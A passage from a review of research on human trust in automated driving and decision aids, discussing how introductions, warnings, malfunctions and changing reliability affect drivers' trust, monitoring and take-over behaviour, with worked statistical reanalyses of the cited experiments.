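Stuck and Tomlinson found a strong negative relationship between relational risk and trust in earlier research, but whether the two are simply opposites depends on how strong that relationship is compared with the random error in the questionnaires. A questionnaire's reliability, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of the variation in its scores that is not random error. If two questionnaires each have a reliability of 0.8, the correlation between their scores will be about 0.8 times the correlation between the attitudes themselves. An observed correlation of −0.8 would then imply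 that trust and relational risk are perfect opposites, while −0.6 would imply a true correlation of −0.75, so the two could differ somewhat.

The risk questionnaires are a weak point. Perello-March, Burns and colleagues, in *How Do Drivers Perceive Risks During Automated Driving Scenarios?* (2023), note that Li and colleagues took their risk scale from a 2008 study by Rajaonah and others. Perello-March's team chose not to use it, partly because it still needed validation, and knew of no validated questionnaire for perceived risk in driving. Stuck, who worked on the 2019 experiments, developed and validated scales for relational and situational risk in her 2020 doctoral thesis at Georgia Tech. *Measuring perceived risk in intelligent system interaction* still calls the existing tools inadequate and presents another new scale.

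*The roles of initial trust and perceived risk in public's acceptance* (2019), a survey of attitudes to Level 3 vehicles, treats perceived safety risk as separate from initial trust and as one of several influences on it, along with perceived usefulness, ease of use and privacy risk. The model fitted the answers of 216 people well, but this is only modest support for it. People gave all their answers in one survey, and a model in which distrust makes a car seem dangerous might fit about as well.

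Readers cannot tell from a scale's name which kind of risk or trust it measures. In *Development and validation of the situational trust scale for automated driving (STS-AD)*, Holthausen tested a scale for situational trust and found that people gave different scores after watching a video in which the automation nearly failed than after videos without a near failure. A near failure is evidence about the car as well as the situation, so the scores may also reflect trust in the car in general.

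An experiment could separate relational risk from trust by changing what a failure costs the driver without changing the car. Researchers might tell half the drivers that a collision will cost them £1 of their fee and the other half £20, while keeping the road, traffic and automation the same for everyone. If the £20 group rates the car as riskier to depend on but just as capable, the two concepts are distinct. If both ratings change together, relational risk adds little to what a trust questionnaire already measures. Reliability information can't provide this test, because a change in the chance of failure should affect both ratings.

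Relational risk may plausibly be a separate concept from trust, but researchers have not yet cleanly separated the two by experiment. The distinction is still useful in practice, because someone can think well of a car and refuse to use it with a baby in the back seat, and a leaflet with better reliability figures might not change their mind.

### Introductions designed to raise or lower trust

*Effect of Reliability Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust in Human‐Vehicle* (2025) reports a simulator experiment in which each participant completed 16 trials with an automated driving system. The researchers set the system's reliability at 100%, 75% or 50% and described it in positive or negative terms. Higher reliability increased trust but reduced situation awareness, a driver's grasp of what is happening around the car. Participants trusted the system more when it raised a false alarm than when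 it missed something, but they had better situation awareness and more success at the task when it missed something.

Körber, Baseler and Bengler (2018) tested how far an introduction alone could produce this kind of inattention. Forty people drove for 17 minutes on a simulated motorway in a car with conditional automation (Level 3). One group received introductory information meant to promote trust in the system, and the other received information meant to lower it. In the first and third of three situations, drivers could take over but did not need to. In the second, they had to take over to avoid a collision. Drivers had another task between the situations, and the researchers recorded where they looked.

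The introductions produced a medium-sized difference in reported trust. Drivers in the trust-promoted group also looked less at the road and instruments and more at the other task. In the critical situation, they took over 1,154 milliseconds later on average, during which a car at 120 km/h travels about 38 metres. They also came closer to crashing. Their minimum time-to-collision, the time left before the car would hit an obstacle if its speed and direction stayed the same, was 933 milliseconds shorter. Six drivers hit the obstacle, all in the trust-promoted group.

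Six collisions against none could be luck in such a small experiment, but it probably isn't. Suppose that each group had 20 drivers, and that the same six people would have crashed whichever introduction they had received. The chance that random assignment would put all six in the trust-promoted group is the number of ways to choose six people from that group divided by the number of ways to choose six from everybody:

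C(20,6) / C(40,6) = 38,760 / 3,838,380 ≈ 0.010

Fisher's exact test also counts the equally extreme case in which all six collisions fall in the other group, which gives p ≈ 0.02. The size of the effect is much less certain. The collision rate was 30% (six out of 20) in one group, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 54%, and zero in the other, with an interval of zero to about 17%.

Körber and colleagues conclude that the introduction influences trust, and that trust influences how much drivers monitor the road. Participants who reported more trust spent less time looking at the road and instruments, which fits Lee and See's feedback loop. But the researchers assigned people to introductions, not to levels of trust. An enthusiastic introduction might also reduce monitoring directly, by leading drivers to think that watching the road isn't part of their job, however much trust they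 report. The collisions are evidence about the effect of the introduction whether or not trust explains it.

According to the abstract, the odds that a driver would overrule the automation in the two non-critical situations were 3.65 and 5 times higher in the trust-promoted group than in the trust-lowered group. If a quarter of the trust-lowered group had overruled the system, odds five times as high would mean that about 62% of the trust-promoted group did. The result is puzzling because the trust-promoted group otherwise relied on the automation more, and people who trust a car more should have less reason to overrule it when nothing is wrong. The abstract may have the groups reversed, or "overrule" may include taking control for reasons other than doubt, such as impatience with a cautious car among drivers with high expectations. The abstract doesn't explain the result, and until one of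 these readings is confirmed, the figures are poor evidence for any view of trust.

Despite the difference in collisions, the experiment cannot show that the less trusting drivers were better calibrated. With only one critical event, whichever group watched the road more was likely to do better in it. Had the car driven perfectly for the full 17 minutes, the trust-lowered group would have gained nothing from watching the road more and would have got less done.

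The experiment also had no group with a neutral introduction, so the difference between the groups might come mostly from praise that made people careless or mostly from warnings that made them careful. A manufacturer deciding whether to tone down its advertising or add a warning would want to know which. Still, the experiment gives the best reason to treat introductions as a safety matter. The groups differed moderately on a questionnaire, but one had six collisions and the other had none, so researchers who record only trust ratings could easily dismiss an introduction as harmless.

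### Hearing about take-over requests and practising them

Hergeth, Lorenz and Krems (2017) tested preparation for take-over requests, which gives drivers more specific guidance than general praise or doubt about the system. One group of drivers received no preparation, a second received a description of take-over requests, a third experienced them, and a fourth received both. All four groups then faced two take-over situations in the simulator. The drivers rated their trust before and after experiencing the system.

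Preparation helped more in the first take-over than in the second, possibly because drivers learn from the first take-over itself. A driver who has never heard the signal must work out what it means, look up, find the wheel and judge the traffic. By the second request, even an unprepared driver has done all this once, so preparation adds less. On a real road, though, the first request may come in traffic, where learning from it carries some risk.

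The unprepared drivers reported the highest trust both before and after they used the system, although trust rose with use in all four groups. Preparation therefore improved performance in the first take-over but lowered trust, and a manufacturer that judged its training by customers' trust scores would have chosen to give none. Preparation probably lowered trust because drivers who learn about take-over requests learn that the car has limits. Drivers who hear nothing about limits may imagine that the car has none, as the idea of a perfect automation schema would predict. The prepared drivers' lower trust was not necessarily more accurate, because accuracy depends on how often the car would need help, and a person can learn how to respond to a signal without learning how often to expect it.

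The design could show whether practice prepares drivers better than a description, because it includes each separately and both together. However, the main findings in the abstract concern preparation in general, so they support preparing drivers in some way but don't establish that practice is better. The difference matters because a description takes a page in a manual, while practice needs a simulator, a test track or a quiet road. If the group that received both did no better than the group that only practised, drivers who had practised would gain nothing from also reading a description.

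Hergeth and colleagues also point out that most earlier studies of take-over requests, though not all, began with a training session in which participants got used to the requests. These sessions are a form of introductory information, although researchers tended to treat them as routine preparation. They can hide how drivers respond to their first request. Two experiments that give drivers the same leaflet may therefore produce different results because only one let them practise first.

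### Risk without advance information about limits

Drivers who aren't told where a car will struggle may still work it out from what they see. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek tested this in *How Can I Trust You* (2025) with 40 drivers, aged 19 to 52, who had little or no experience of automated driving. The researchers deliberately told them nothing about the system's limits, to see how well people adapt on the spot. They did tell the drivers that they could do other things while the automation was on but remained responsible for safety. A tablet in the car played YouTube videos.

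After a practice drive, each person drove 33 kilometres of motorway in sunshine with highly reliable automation. They then drove the same stretch under high risk. To create that risk, the researchers reduced visibility with heavy rain, made the car swerve slightly towards the lane marking four times, and said that half of the advertised payment depended on how well the drive went. Everybody received the full amount. Eight times in each drive, the researchers asked over the intercom how much the driver trusted the system at that moment, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). Eye-tracking glasses recorded where drivers looked.

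| Average per drive | Low-risk drive | High-risk drive | Size of the difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, from 1 to 7 | 5.72 | 3.77 | 1.78 |
| Manual take-overs | 1.32 | 3.32 | 1.13 |
| Looking time spent on the video | 42.5% | 27.4% | 0.72 |

Without any advance warning, people trusted the car less, took control more often and watched the road more. All three differences were statistically clear, although the take-over figures come from 34 drivers and the gaze figures from 33. Ebinger and colleagues conclude that drivers respond appropriately to risk.

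The drivers did respond, but it is hard to tell whether they responded to the rain, the money or the swerves. The rain made the whole drive more dangerous, and the money raised its stakes. The swerves were evidence that the car could not hold its line, and a driver might well have trusted it less after four of them on a dry day with nothing to lose. Two extra take-overs in a drive with four swerves could be reactions to the swerves alone. The researchers reasonably describe a slight swerve as a sign that something worse might happen, but that is a sign of relational risk. They measured trust, take-overs and gaze but did not ask how risky the situation or the car seemed, relying instead on an earlier simulator study in which bad weather had made driving seem riskier. To separate the influences, an experiment would need some drives with rain and no swerves, and others with swerves and no rain.

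Everyone also completed the low-risk drive first. Ebinger and colleagues defend this order by arguing that trust usually grows with use, so it should have been higher on the second drive, not lower. That answers the simplest objection but overlooks the possibility that a smooth first drive led people to expect more of the same, in which case the swerves would have disappointed them more than if they had come first. Drivers might also have grown bored with the videos and looked at the road more for that reason, rather than because of the risk.

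The researchers also told participants that each drive used a different version of the automation, to keep the drives distinct. This was introductory information about the system, though it didn't describe the system's limits. A driver who met rain and swerves in the second version had good reason to think it was worse than the first. The fall in trust may therefore reflect a comparison between two supposed versions as well as a reaction to danger.

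The result is still important, because a fall of nearly two points on a seven-point scale is large, and trust, use of the system and gaze all moved in the same direction. Several earlier driving studies found that people who trusted automation more monitored it less, but others found no such link. Ebinger and colleagues also describe a study of decision assistance under risk in which people's trust did not match how much they checked the automation. The description fits Hoesterey and Onnasch's 2023 study of how risk affects what they call trust attitude and trust behaviour.

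People may check an aid's recommendations more when a mistake would do more harm, without trusting the aid any less, just as they double-check the details of a large bank transfer. In the driving study, the automation also performed worse in the risky drive, so drivers had reason both to look up more and to trust it less. The two results are compatible if higher stakes alone increase checking without reducing trust, but higher stakes and worse performance together increase checking and reduce trust. An experimenter could test this by raising the stakes and worsening the performance separately.

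The wider evidence on risk and reliance is just as uneven. Ebinger and colleagues mention a general decision task in which people relied less on automated suggestions when wrong decisions cost more. In a desktop driving game, people took over more often when the scenes became more extreme, with burning cars and corpses on the road. But in another experiment, higher risk did not reduce people's reliance on navigation suggestions. The dissertation *The Influence of Risk on Trust in Automation* reports two experiments, the first with an autonomous teammate. Failures during training reduced people's trust, but the evidence that higher risk reduced it was mixed. Automation errors therefore seem to lower trust more consistently than danger alone does, which is another reason to suspect that the swerves accounted for much of the effect in the 2025 drives.

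No experiment has yet combined danger with advance information. Ebinger and colleagues call for studies that compare drivers who know about possible failures with drivers who do not. A study that warned some drivers about heavy rain would also need drives in sunshine, to show whether the warning made them more watchful only in the rain. *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception* used a related design, pairing high, low or no risk information with real videos of automated cars that did or did not make errors. This separates what people are told from what the car does, but people watching a video cannot take back control.

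### What simulated danger can and cannot show

Simulated hazards make people feel at risk. Perello-March and colleagues put volunteers in a full-sized car body surrounded by a curved screen and analysed data from 20 of them. The volunteers knew they would not have to drive. The car took them through suburbs and then a busy city centre in heavy rain, until a lorry came out of a side road at 60 mph and the car swerved into a garden fence. Afterwards, participants reported moderate risk for the whole trip and more for the accident. Forehead sensors showed that blood oxygenation in the front of the brain rose as traffic became more complex, and further still during the hazard.

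Researchers also use this kind of brain activity to measure mental workload, and a busy street gives a person more to look at, so it isn't a pure measure of fear. Other bodily signals are also hard to interpret. In *Modelling perceived risk and trust in driving automation*, drivers' hearts beat faster during merging and braking events, but heart rate didn't reflect how critical the event was. Pupil size followed perceived risk only in the most critical events. Pressing the brake was a better sign of high perceived risk and low trust. Behaviour that could prevent a crash is probably the most useful measure to record in a simulator, because its meaning doesn't depend on how frightened the driver is.

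The timing of questions about risk can also affect the answers. Perello-March and colleagues describe a video experiment by Borowsky and Oron-Gilad, who found that people judging risk in real time gave more weight to how likely a crash was, while people judging in hindsight paid more attention to how bad it would have been. Because a leaflet about reliability concerns likelihood, a questionnaire at the end of the drive might underestimate the leaflet's effect on how risky the drive felt at the time. Pausing the simulation to ask would make it less realistic. Short spoken questions during the drive, like those about trust in the 2025 study, are a reasonable compromise.

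A simulator cannot reproduce the risk of injury. Losing half a participation fee is a real loss, but a small and limited one. Drivers who know they are safe may leave the automation on for longer, out of curiosity or to see what the experimenter has planned. Real danger might lead people to watch the road despite a glowing introduction, in which case a simulator exaggerates the introduction's effect. Or the introduction might matter more on the road, where people want reassurance more. Researchers can't settle this in a simulator. *On road trust and perceived risk in level 2 automation* found that driving conditions did not affect trust in the automation, which is one reason for caution about applying simulator results to real roads.

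Participants also know that someone designed the drive. A person told that a system is excellent may look away partly because the experimenter seems to expect it, and a person told about its weaknesses may guess that one of them is about to appear. The second guess is reasonable, because one critical event in a 17-minute drive is a rate of about three and a half per hour, and a car that needed its driver to intervene that often would never reach the market. A warning therefore becomes useful quickly in the simulator. A driver on a real motorway might follow the same warning for months before meeting the situation it describes, and every uneventful trip would give them a reason to stop watching.

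For these reasons, the 30% collision rate among the trust-promoted drivers does not predict the rate on real roads. It depends on the obstacle the researchers chose, the time they allowed and the task they gave people. Even small details of the task can matter. Ebinger and colleagues noticed that drivers had to pause the video by hand before or after dealing with a swerve, which complicated their reactions, and they suggest that videos in cars should pause automatically.

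Differences between groups are more reliable than the rates themselves. When researchers assign introductions at random and everyone meets the same obstacle, the artificial setting is the same for both groups, so a difference in gaze or take-over time shows that the introduction had an effect. These experiments do not show how long the effect lasts, because participants hear the introduction just before they set off and finish the drive within the hour, whereas the owner of a new car may read the manual once and then drive the car for years.

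## Whether early information still matters after people use the system

To find out whether early information still matters once people have used a system, researchers measure trust repeatedly, over a single drive or several weeks. Their results bear on three claims. The first is that early information loses its effect because people forget or stop believing whatever their experience does not confirm. The second is that early information limits the loss of trust after a failure, because an expected failure does less damage than a surprise. The third is that a system's early performance determines how much people trust it from then on, regardless of what they read beforehand or how well it works later. More than one of these claims can be true, so each needs its own evidence. For example, a person may forget a warning and still trust the system more for having read it.

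### Three descriptions of the same cruise control

Beggiato and Krems (2013) compared what people read about a system with what they later learned by using it. The system was adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows the car to keep its distance from the vehicle in front. Its sensors cannot handle every situation, so the driver sometimes has to step in. The researchers chose 51 people from 396 applicants and divided them into three matched groups of 17. One group read a realistic description that covered all the potential failures. The second read an idealised description that mentioned none. The third read an incorrect description, which added warnings about failures that never occurred. Everyone then drove the same 56 km of simulated motorway three times within six weeks, using the same cruise control.

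Trust rose steadily in the realistic group, even though these drivers experienced the system's failures. It also rose in the over-warned group, from a lower starting point. In the idealised group it fell throughout. Beggiato's doctoral thesis, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, which covers the same experiment, concludes that leaving out a system's problems raises trust only briefly.

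The idealised group therefore began with slightly more trust than the realistic group and ended with less. Violated expectations could explain this reversal, but so could a difference in what drivers counted as a failure. Suppose one driver has read that the system can stop detecting the car ahead on a sharp bend, and another has not. When this happens, the first driver may regard it as normal operation and the second as a fault. Because they would count different numbers of failures on the same drive, their trust would diverge even if both learned rationally.

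The researchers also tested whether drivers could tell when the system was about to need help. They gave everyone a visual task to do while driving and recorded how often they completed it, reasoning that drivers who expect trouble will do less of the task. Drivers given the realistic description did less of it when a difficult situation was developing. Drivers given the idealised description learned to do this only after experiencing such a situation once, and then did so in similar situations on later drives.

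This result is better evidence of calibration than the trust ratings are, because the informed drivers changed their behaviour in the particular situations the system handled badly, which shows good resolution. But the uninformed drivers learned much the same thing from one encounter. In Hergeth and colleagues' experiment, preparation for take-over requests likewise helped most the first time.

In the idealised group, attention became better matched to the system's limits while trust kept falling. The trust ratings alone would have shown growing disappointment but not the learning. *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control* (Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2015) also found that understanding and trust can have different effects. Users' mental model of the cruise control influenced how they reacted when it failed, but their trust in it did not.

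### Warnings that experience does not confirm

As people used the cruise control, all three groups' mental models of it converged towards the realistic group's. People who had read the idealised description added the failures they encountered. Those whose description had wrongly warned of too many problems tended to drop the ones that never occurred, and by the second drive they were already less watchful for them.

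Dropping a false warning is an improvement, but a driver may be unable to tell whether a warning about a rare problem is false. Suppose a driver thinks a warning is as likely to be true as false, and that a false warning describes a problem that never happens. The driver then completes three drives, totalling 168 km, without a failure. If a true warning would mean a failure every 56 km on average, the chance of driving that far without one is e⁻³, or about 5%, and Bayes' rule cuts the driver's belief in the warning from 50% to about 5%. If a true warning would mean a failure every 10,000 km on average, 168 km without a failure is likely whether the warning is true or false, and belief should fall only to 49.6%. A driver who discards both warnings equally fast therefore discards the second without good reason.

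People seem to forget true warnings. In a follow-up on real roads, 15 people read the owner's manual and then drove a car with adaptive cruise control ten times over two months. The limits they never encountered tended to disappear from their mental models too. Beggiato's thesis recommends reminding drivers of a system's limits occasionally, for instance on the car's display. That seems sensible, although people may learn to ignore a reminder about something that never happens, just as operators learn to ignore an alarm that is usually false. It might help to say how rare the problem is, so that drivers understand that a month without it is only weak evidence that it can't happen.

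Experience does not always correct a mental model. In *Designer Driving* (Kazi, Stanton and colleagues, 2007), 15 students read a manual for adaptive cruise control and then used the system in a simulator for five minutes a day over ten days. The system always worked for five students, failed on half the days for another five, and failed every day for the rest, suddenly accelerating once the car passed 50 mph. After driving each day, the students arranged labelled notes into a picture of how they thought the system worked. Their pictures soon became stable but did not match the designers' model.

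Trust rose over the ten days in the group with the reliable system. In the group whose system failed every day, the typical rating stayed at "moderate". Kazi and colleagues consider this trust inappropriate and suggest that the students were biased towards automation. But with five people in each group, the study could reliably detect only a large difference. The groups differed significantly on only one of the ten days, which could easily be chance. The students may also have felt little need to rate the system lower because a simulated car that speeds up does no harm. If nothing in the manual explained why the car would accelerate by itself, the fault may have been harder to learn from than those in Beggiato and Krems's experiment.

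What people think of automation before they use it can influence their behaviour throughout a first drive. In *How the initial level of trust in automated driving impacts drivers' behaviour*, Manchon, Bueno and Navarro (2022) measured initial trust in 90 people and invited the 20 most trustful and the 20 most distrustful to a simulator, where they spent about half an hour in a highly automated car. The car handled two critical situations without asking them to take over. Trust rose in both groups, but the trustful drivers spent less time watching the road and more time on other activities than the distrustful drivers.

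People chosen for extreme scores tend to score closer to the average when measured again. This could explain part of the rise among the distrustful drivers, but it would have lowered scores among the trustful ones. The difference in behaviour is harder to interpret because the researchers selected people for their initial trust rather than creating it. For example, 14 of the 20 distrustful drivers were women, compared with six of the 20 trustful ones. An introduction that gave people the same level of trust might not affect their driving in the same way.

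### Whether a warning softens a malfunction

Kraus and colleagues tested whether information protects trust by measuring drivers' trust many times during a single session. In both experiments, drivers played a game on a tablet while a simulated car drove on the motorway and overtook by itself. After each overtaking manoeuvre, the researchers paused the simulation and gave drivers a short trust questionnaire. Partway through, the car malfunctioned for some drivers. It gave a warning signal, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road, which the researchers called its safe mode.

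The first experiment had 31 participants. All of them experienced one unexplained malfunction during practice, and 16 had another in the main drive. The second experiment had 47 participants and compared two introductions. The uninformed drivers learned only that the car would enter a safe mode if it malfunctioned, and they had no malfunction during practice. The informed drivers also learned in detail what the safe mode would do, and that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a lorry, could interfere with the sensors. They experienced a malfunction during practice.

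The table shows average trust ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, at three points around the malfunction. Groups without a malfunction rated their trust at the same points in the drive.

| Group | Before | Just after | Next rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, malfunction (16 people) | 5.69 | 5.06 | 5.74 |
| First experiment, no malfunction (15) | 5.33 | 5.22 | 5.49 |
| Second experiment, uninformed, malfunction (11) | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 |
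| Second experiment, informed, malfunction (12) | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 |
| Second experiment, uninformed, no malfunction (13) | 5.98 | 6.09 | 6.11 |
| Second experiment, informed, no malfunction (11) | 5.73 | 5.61 | 5.93 |

In the second experiment, uninformed drivers' trust fell by almost half a point after the malfunction and recovered by the next rating. Informed drivers' trust fell by less than a tenth of a point. Kraus and colleagues conclude that transparent information beforehand can prevent this temporary loss.

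They also found little sign that the information lowered initial trust. Before the main drive, trust averaged 5.33 in the uninformed groups and 5.19 in the informed ones, a difference that was not significant. The sample was small, though, and the 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from about −0.4 to 0.7 points, so the information could still have lowered trust noticeably. Beggiato and Krems's over-warned group did start with less trust, but its members had read about problems the system did not have.

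One weakness in the evidence for protection is that informed drivers had both an explanation and practice, so either could have helped them. Everyone in the first experiment had practised a malfunction without an explanation, and those who met another still lost 0.63 points. Practice alone evidently did not prevent the loss, which points to the explanation or to the two together. This comparison is only suggestive, because the experiments had different participants and the first also included take-over requests.

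The second weakness is that the dip in trust was significant among 11 uninformed drivers and not among 12 informed ones, which doesn't show that the two dips differed. A test on so few drivers can easily miss a real dip. The proper test compares the dips directly, and the published figures allow a rough comparison. Uninformed drivers' trust just after the malfunction was 0.45 points below the average of their previous and next ratings, compared with 0.12 points for informed drivers.

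Dividing each dip by the square root of its published F statistic (5.65 and 1.87) gives standard errors of about 0.19 and 0.09. The dips differ by 0.33 points, with a standard error of √(0.19² + 0.09²), or about 0.21. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.12 to 0.77 (p ≈ 0.14), so the results favour protection but don't establish it.

Ratings from informed drivers who had no malfunction fell by 0.22 points at the same moment, more than ratings from informed drivers who had one. Kraus and colleagues suspect that the questionnaire, which was longer at that point, may have made people more critical. Dips of one or two tenths of a point are therefore too small to interpret.

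Even if the protection is real, it no longer mattered by the end of the drive. At the last rating after an overtaking manoeuvre, trust averaged 5.96 among uninformed drivers who had experienced the malfunction and 5.90 among informed ones. In contrast, Beggiato and Krems's idealised group, who had read a description that left out the problems and then met problems repeatedly, was still losing trust after six weeks. Kraus's uninformed drivers knew that malfunctions were possible and met only one, which the car resolved by stopping safely.

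Repeated take-over requests may also matter. In the first experiment, trust fell after one take-over request and then recovered. After a second request near the end, it fell again and was still falling at the final rating, whether or not drivers had experienced a malfunction. In the group without a malfunction, trust fell from 5.72 before the second request to 5.12 just after it and 5.02 at the end.

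These results do not show whether the explanation improved trust calibration or made drivers more lenient towards faults in general, because the explanation covered every fault the informed drivers met. The researchers also recorded only what drivers said about their trust, so it is unknown whether the explanation changed how closely they watched the road.

### Whether early failures do more damage than late ones

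If first experience dominates, an early failure should damage trust more than a later one. *How Can I Trust You* tested this on a third drive, after its 40 drivers had finished their low-risk and high-risk drives. The car twice swerved hard into the neighbouring lane for about 20 seconds. For half the drivers this happened within the first 10 km, and for the others after more than 20 km. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek expected early failures to reduce trust more, because drivers who had used the system for longer would understand it better and find the failure easier to explain.

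Trust fell by an average of 31% after an early failure and 35% after a late one, a difference that was not significant. Timing could still matter, because the reported averages and spreads imply a wide 95% confidence interval, from a drop about 19 percentage points larger after late failures to one about 12 points larger after early failures. The early failure also came after two other drives, so it was not the drivers' first experience of automation. They may well have carried over opinions from those drives, even though they were told that each drive used a different version of the system.

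In the early-failure group, where enough of the drive remained to follow what happened next, trust dropped at once and recovered more slowly than it had fallen. Drivers also watched the road more when the car failed, but they returned to their usual behaviour about as quickly as they had changed it, while their trust was still recovering.

Two older studies of automation outside driving reached opposite conclusions about the timing of failures. One found late failures more harmful, but it measured trust with a questionnaire at the end, when a late failure was still fresh in people's minds. The other found early failures more harmful after adding up the changes in trust that people reported along the way. Ebinger and colleagues argue that this second method counts more of the recovery period after an early failure, because a session that ends soon after a late failure leaves little time to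 record the low trust that follows.

An invented example shows how both results could come from identical reactions. Two people each rate their trust ten times, and both normally answer 6. A failure lowers the next rating to 4, and each later rating rises by half a point until it is back at 6. One person experiences the failure just before the third rating, and the other just before the tenth.

| Measure | Early failure | Late failure | Apparent conclusion |
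|---|---|---|---|
| Drop at the failure | 2 points | 2 points | No difference |
| Average of all ten ratings | 5.5 | 5.8 | Early is worse |
| Final rating | 6 | 4 | Late is worse |

The right measure of trust depends on the research question. The drop in trust after a failure shows how strongly people react to it, and average trust shows how much they lose over the whole session. A researcher who wants to know whether people will use the system again tomorrow needs to measure trust the next day.

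In *Why Does the Automation Say One Thing but Does Something Else?*, Manchon, Beaufort and colleagues (2022) had simulated automation handle a critical situation badly either right after the start of a drive or right before the end. The early failure had a lasting negative effect on trust, compared with drivers who had not experienced it. But drivers in the late group had seen no failure for most of the drive, so the comparison shows that a failure does lasting harm to trust, not whether an early failure does more harm than a late one. This result is compatible with Ebinger's if drivers react about equally strongly to a failure at any time, but an early one leaves them with lower trust for more of the drive.

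The same experiment varied the information the car displayed during the drive. The display was always correct for some drivers, but sometimes warned others of dangers that weren't there. These false warnings had no effect on trust while the car was driving properly. Manchon and colleagues suggest that the automation's performance affects trust most, and that feedback from the system does not necessarily change it. This seems to favour experience over information, at least when drivers can check the information, as they could here by looking at the road. They cannot do this with a leaflet about conditions they have yet to meet.

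### Automation that improves after a poor start

Software updates and machine learning can improve a system after people have started using it. If a poor first impression lasts, users may keep distrusting a system that has become reliable. Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues tested this online with a simple decision aid in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability* (2024). Participants played geologists who judged soil samples by deciding whether a picture contained more blue or more orange squares. The task was hard because the mix was 51 to 49 and the picture appeared for only 1.2 seconds. The aid gave its recommendation first. Participants judged 50 samples at each of six sites and rated their trust from 0 to 100 after every ten samples.

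In the first experiment, 53 people had an aid that improved from 50% accuracy at the first site to 100% at the last, in steps of ten percentage points. Another 45 had an aid that got worse in the same steps. Trust in the worsening aid started high and fell after a delay. Trust in the improving aid also fell, and kept falling as the aid approached 100% accuracy. Participants' own accuracy rose with the aid's, so they probably followed its advice at least some of the time.

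An aid that is right half the time on a two-way choice is no better than chance, so in a second experiment 49 people began with an aid that was 70% accurate and reached 100% at the fourth site. This time trust rose over the first four sites and then levelled off. Rittenberg and colleagues advise developers to aim for about 70% reliability before releasing a system, though they say the figure may depend on the application.

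That threshold needs more evidence. The researchers recruited the 70% group separately, so people were not randomly assigned to the two aids. At the first site, this group also reported less trust in its aid than the earlier group had reported in the 50% aid, yet it still came to trust its aid more. The difference may depend more on whether the aid was useful enough to keep people's attention than on how much they trusted it at first.

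Participants also had little to learn from, because nobody told them whether their answers were right. They could judge the aid only by how often it agreed with them. Suppose a person is right 70% of the time and makes errors unrelated to the aid's. When the aid's accuracy is p, the two agree in 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) of cases. They would agree 50% of the time if the aid guessed and only 70% if it were perfect, so even a perfect aid would seem wrong three times in ten. Each ten-point improvement in accuracy adds four points of agreement, or two more samples out of 50, which few people would notice.

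Two follow-up experiments changed the procedure. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, asked people to answer before the aid gave its recommendation and then let them change their answer. Among the 80 participants in the analysis, trust hardly changed over the session and did not differ between the improving and worsening aids. Reliance did change, in that when the aid disagreed with them, people switched to its answer more often as it improved and less often as it got worse. The two trends differed significantly, although neither was significant alone.

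This could mean that people sensed changes in the aid that they did not report as trust. A simpler possibility is that people switch more readily when they are wrong, because they are probably less sure of their wrong answers, and a perfect aid disagrees with them only then. Suppose the person who is right 70% of the time switches after 50% of disagreements when they are wrong and 30% when they are right. With a perfect aid, they switch in 50% of disagreements. With an aid that guesses, they are right in 70% of disagreements, so they switch in 0.7 × 30% + 0.3 × 50% = 36%. Their reliance rises with the aid's reliability even though they have learned nothing about the aid. The user still benefits, because the extra switches are mostly to correct answers.

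Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, then told 80 participants the true answer after each of 300 trials, so they could have counted the aid's errors. Those who began with the reliable aid still reported higher trust throughout, and neither group's trust followed the later changes in the aid's reliability. By the last site, their aid was only guessing, yet they trusted it more than the other group trusted an aid that was always right.

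That is the clearest support for the claim that first experience dominates, but there may be an error in the statistics. The test of the difference between the groups has 452 degrees of freedom, but comparing two groups with 80 people in total should give about 78. The analysis may have counted repeated ratings from the same person as if they came from different people, which would make the difference look more certain than it is.

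The three sets of results differ on whether trust falls or stays flat. But in all of them, people who began with an aid that was no better than chance did not come to trust it more as it became perfect, even though its advice was making them more accurate. Rittenberg and colleagues had given participants a reason to reassess the aid at each site by telling them that its accuracy could change, but this did not prevent the problem. None of the experiments tested a more specific message, such as the aid's measured accuracy at the new site.

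## Experiments with decision aids: stated accuracy, explanations and first examples

An introduction can state how accurate a system is, explain why it makes errors or show examples of its work. Most experiments that compare these messages use decision aids, which recommend an answer and leave the decision to the user. Such experiments can show whether people follow good advice and reject bad advice, but in many of them researchers recorded only how people rated the aid.

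### Three early experiments

In *Is knowing more really better?*, Bauhs and Cooke (1994) told people about the development of an expert system, a program that gives advice using specialists' knowledge. This improved people's confidence estimates but had little effect on whether they took the system's advice. Keeping their behavior much the same may have been sensible. Suppose someone who is right 60% of the time correctly lowers their estimate of a system's accuracy from 95% to 80%. They should still take its advice, because it is more likely to be right than they are.

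In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) tested how explaining why an automated aid might err affects trust and reliance. In three studies, students at Cameron University in Oklahoma looked at pictures of terrain and decided, with the aid's help, whether each one contained a camouflaged soldier. The students trusted the aid at first. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even a reliable aid, unless they knew why it might err. Knowing the reason raised both their trust and their reliance, even when the trust was unwarranted.

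The explanation could therefore correct people's overreaction to a good aid's occasional mistakes, but it could also lead them to excuse a bad aid. An explanation would improve calibration more if it helped people recognise which pictures were likely to fool the aid, so that they excused only errors on those pictures.

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) tested the effect of disclosing the reliability of a combat identification aid, which helps a soldier tell friends from enemies. In a simulated task, 24 people used an aid whose reliability varied, and half of them knew how reliable it was. According to Mehrotra and colleagues, people who did not know the aid's reliability trusted and relied on it less than those who did.

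A second finding is more relevant to calibration. *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2025) cites the same study as evidence that users are sensitive to a system's reliability only if they have an accurate description of it or feedback about it. On that reading, disclosure helped people respond to differences between better and worse aids.

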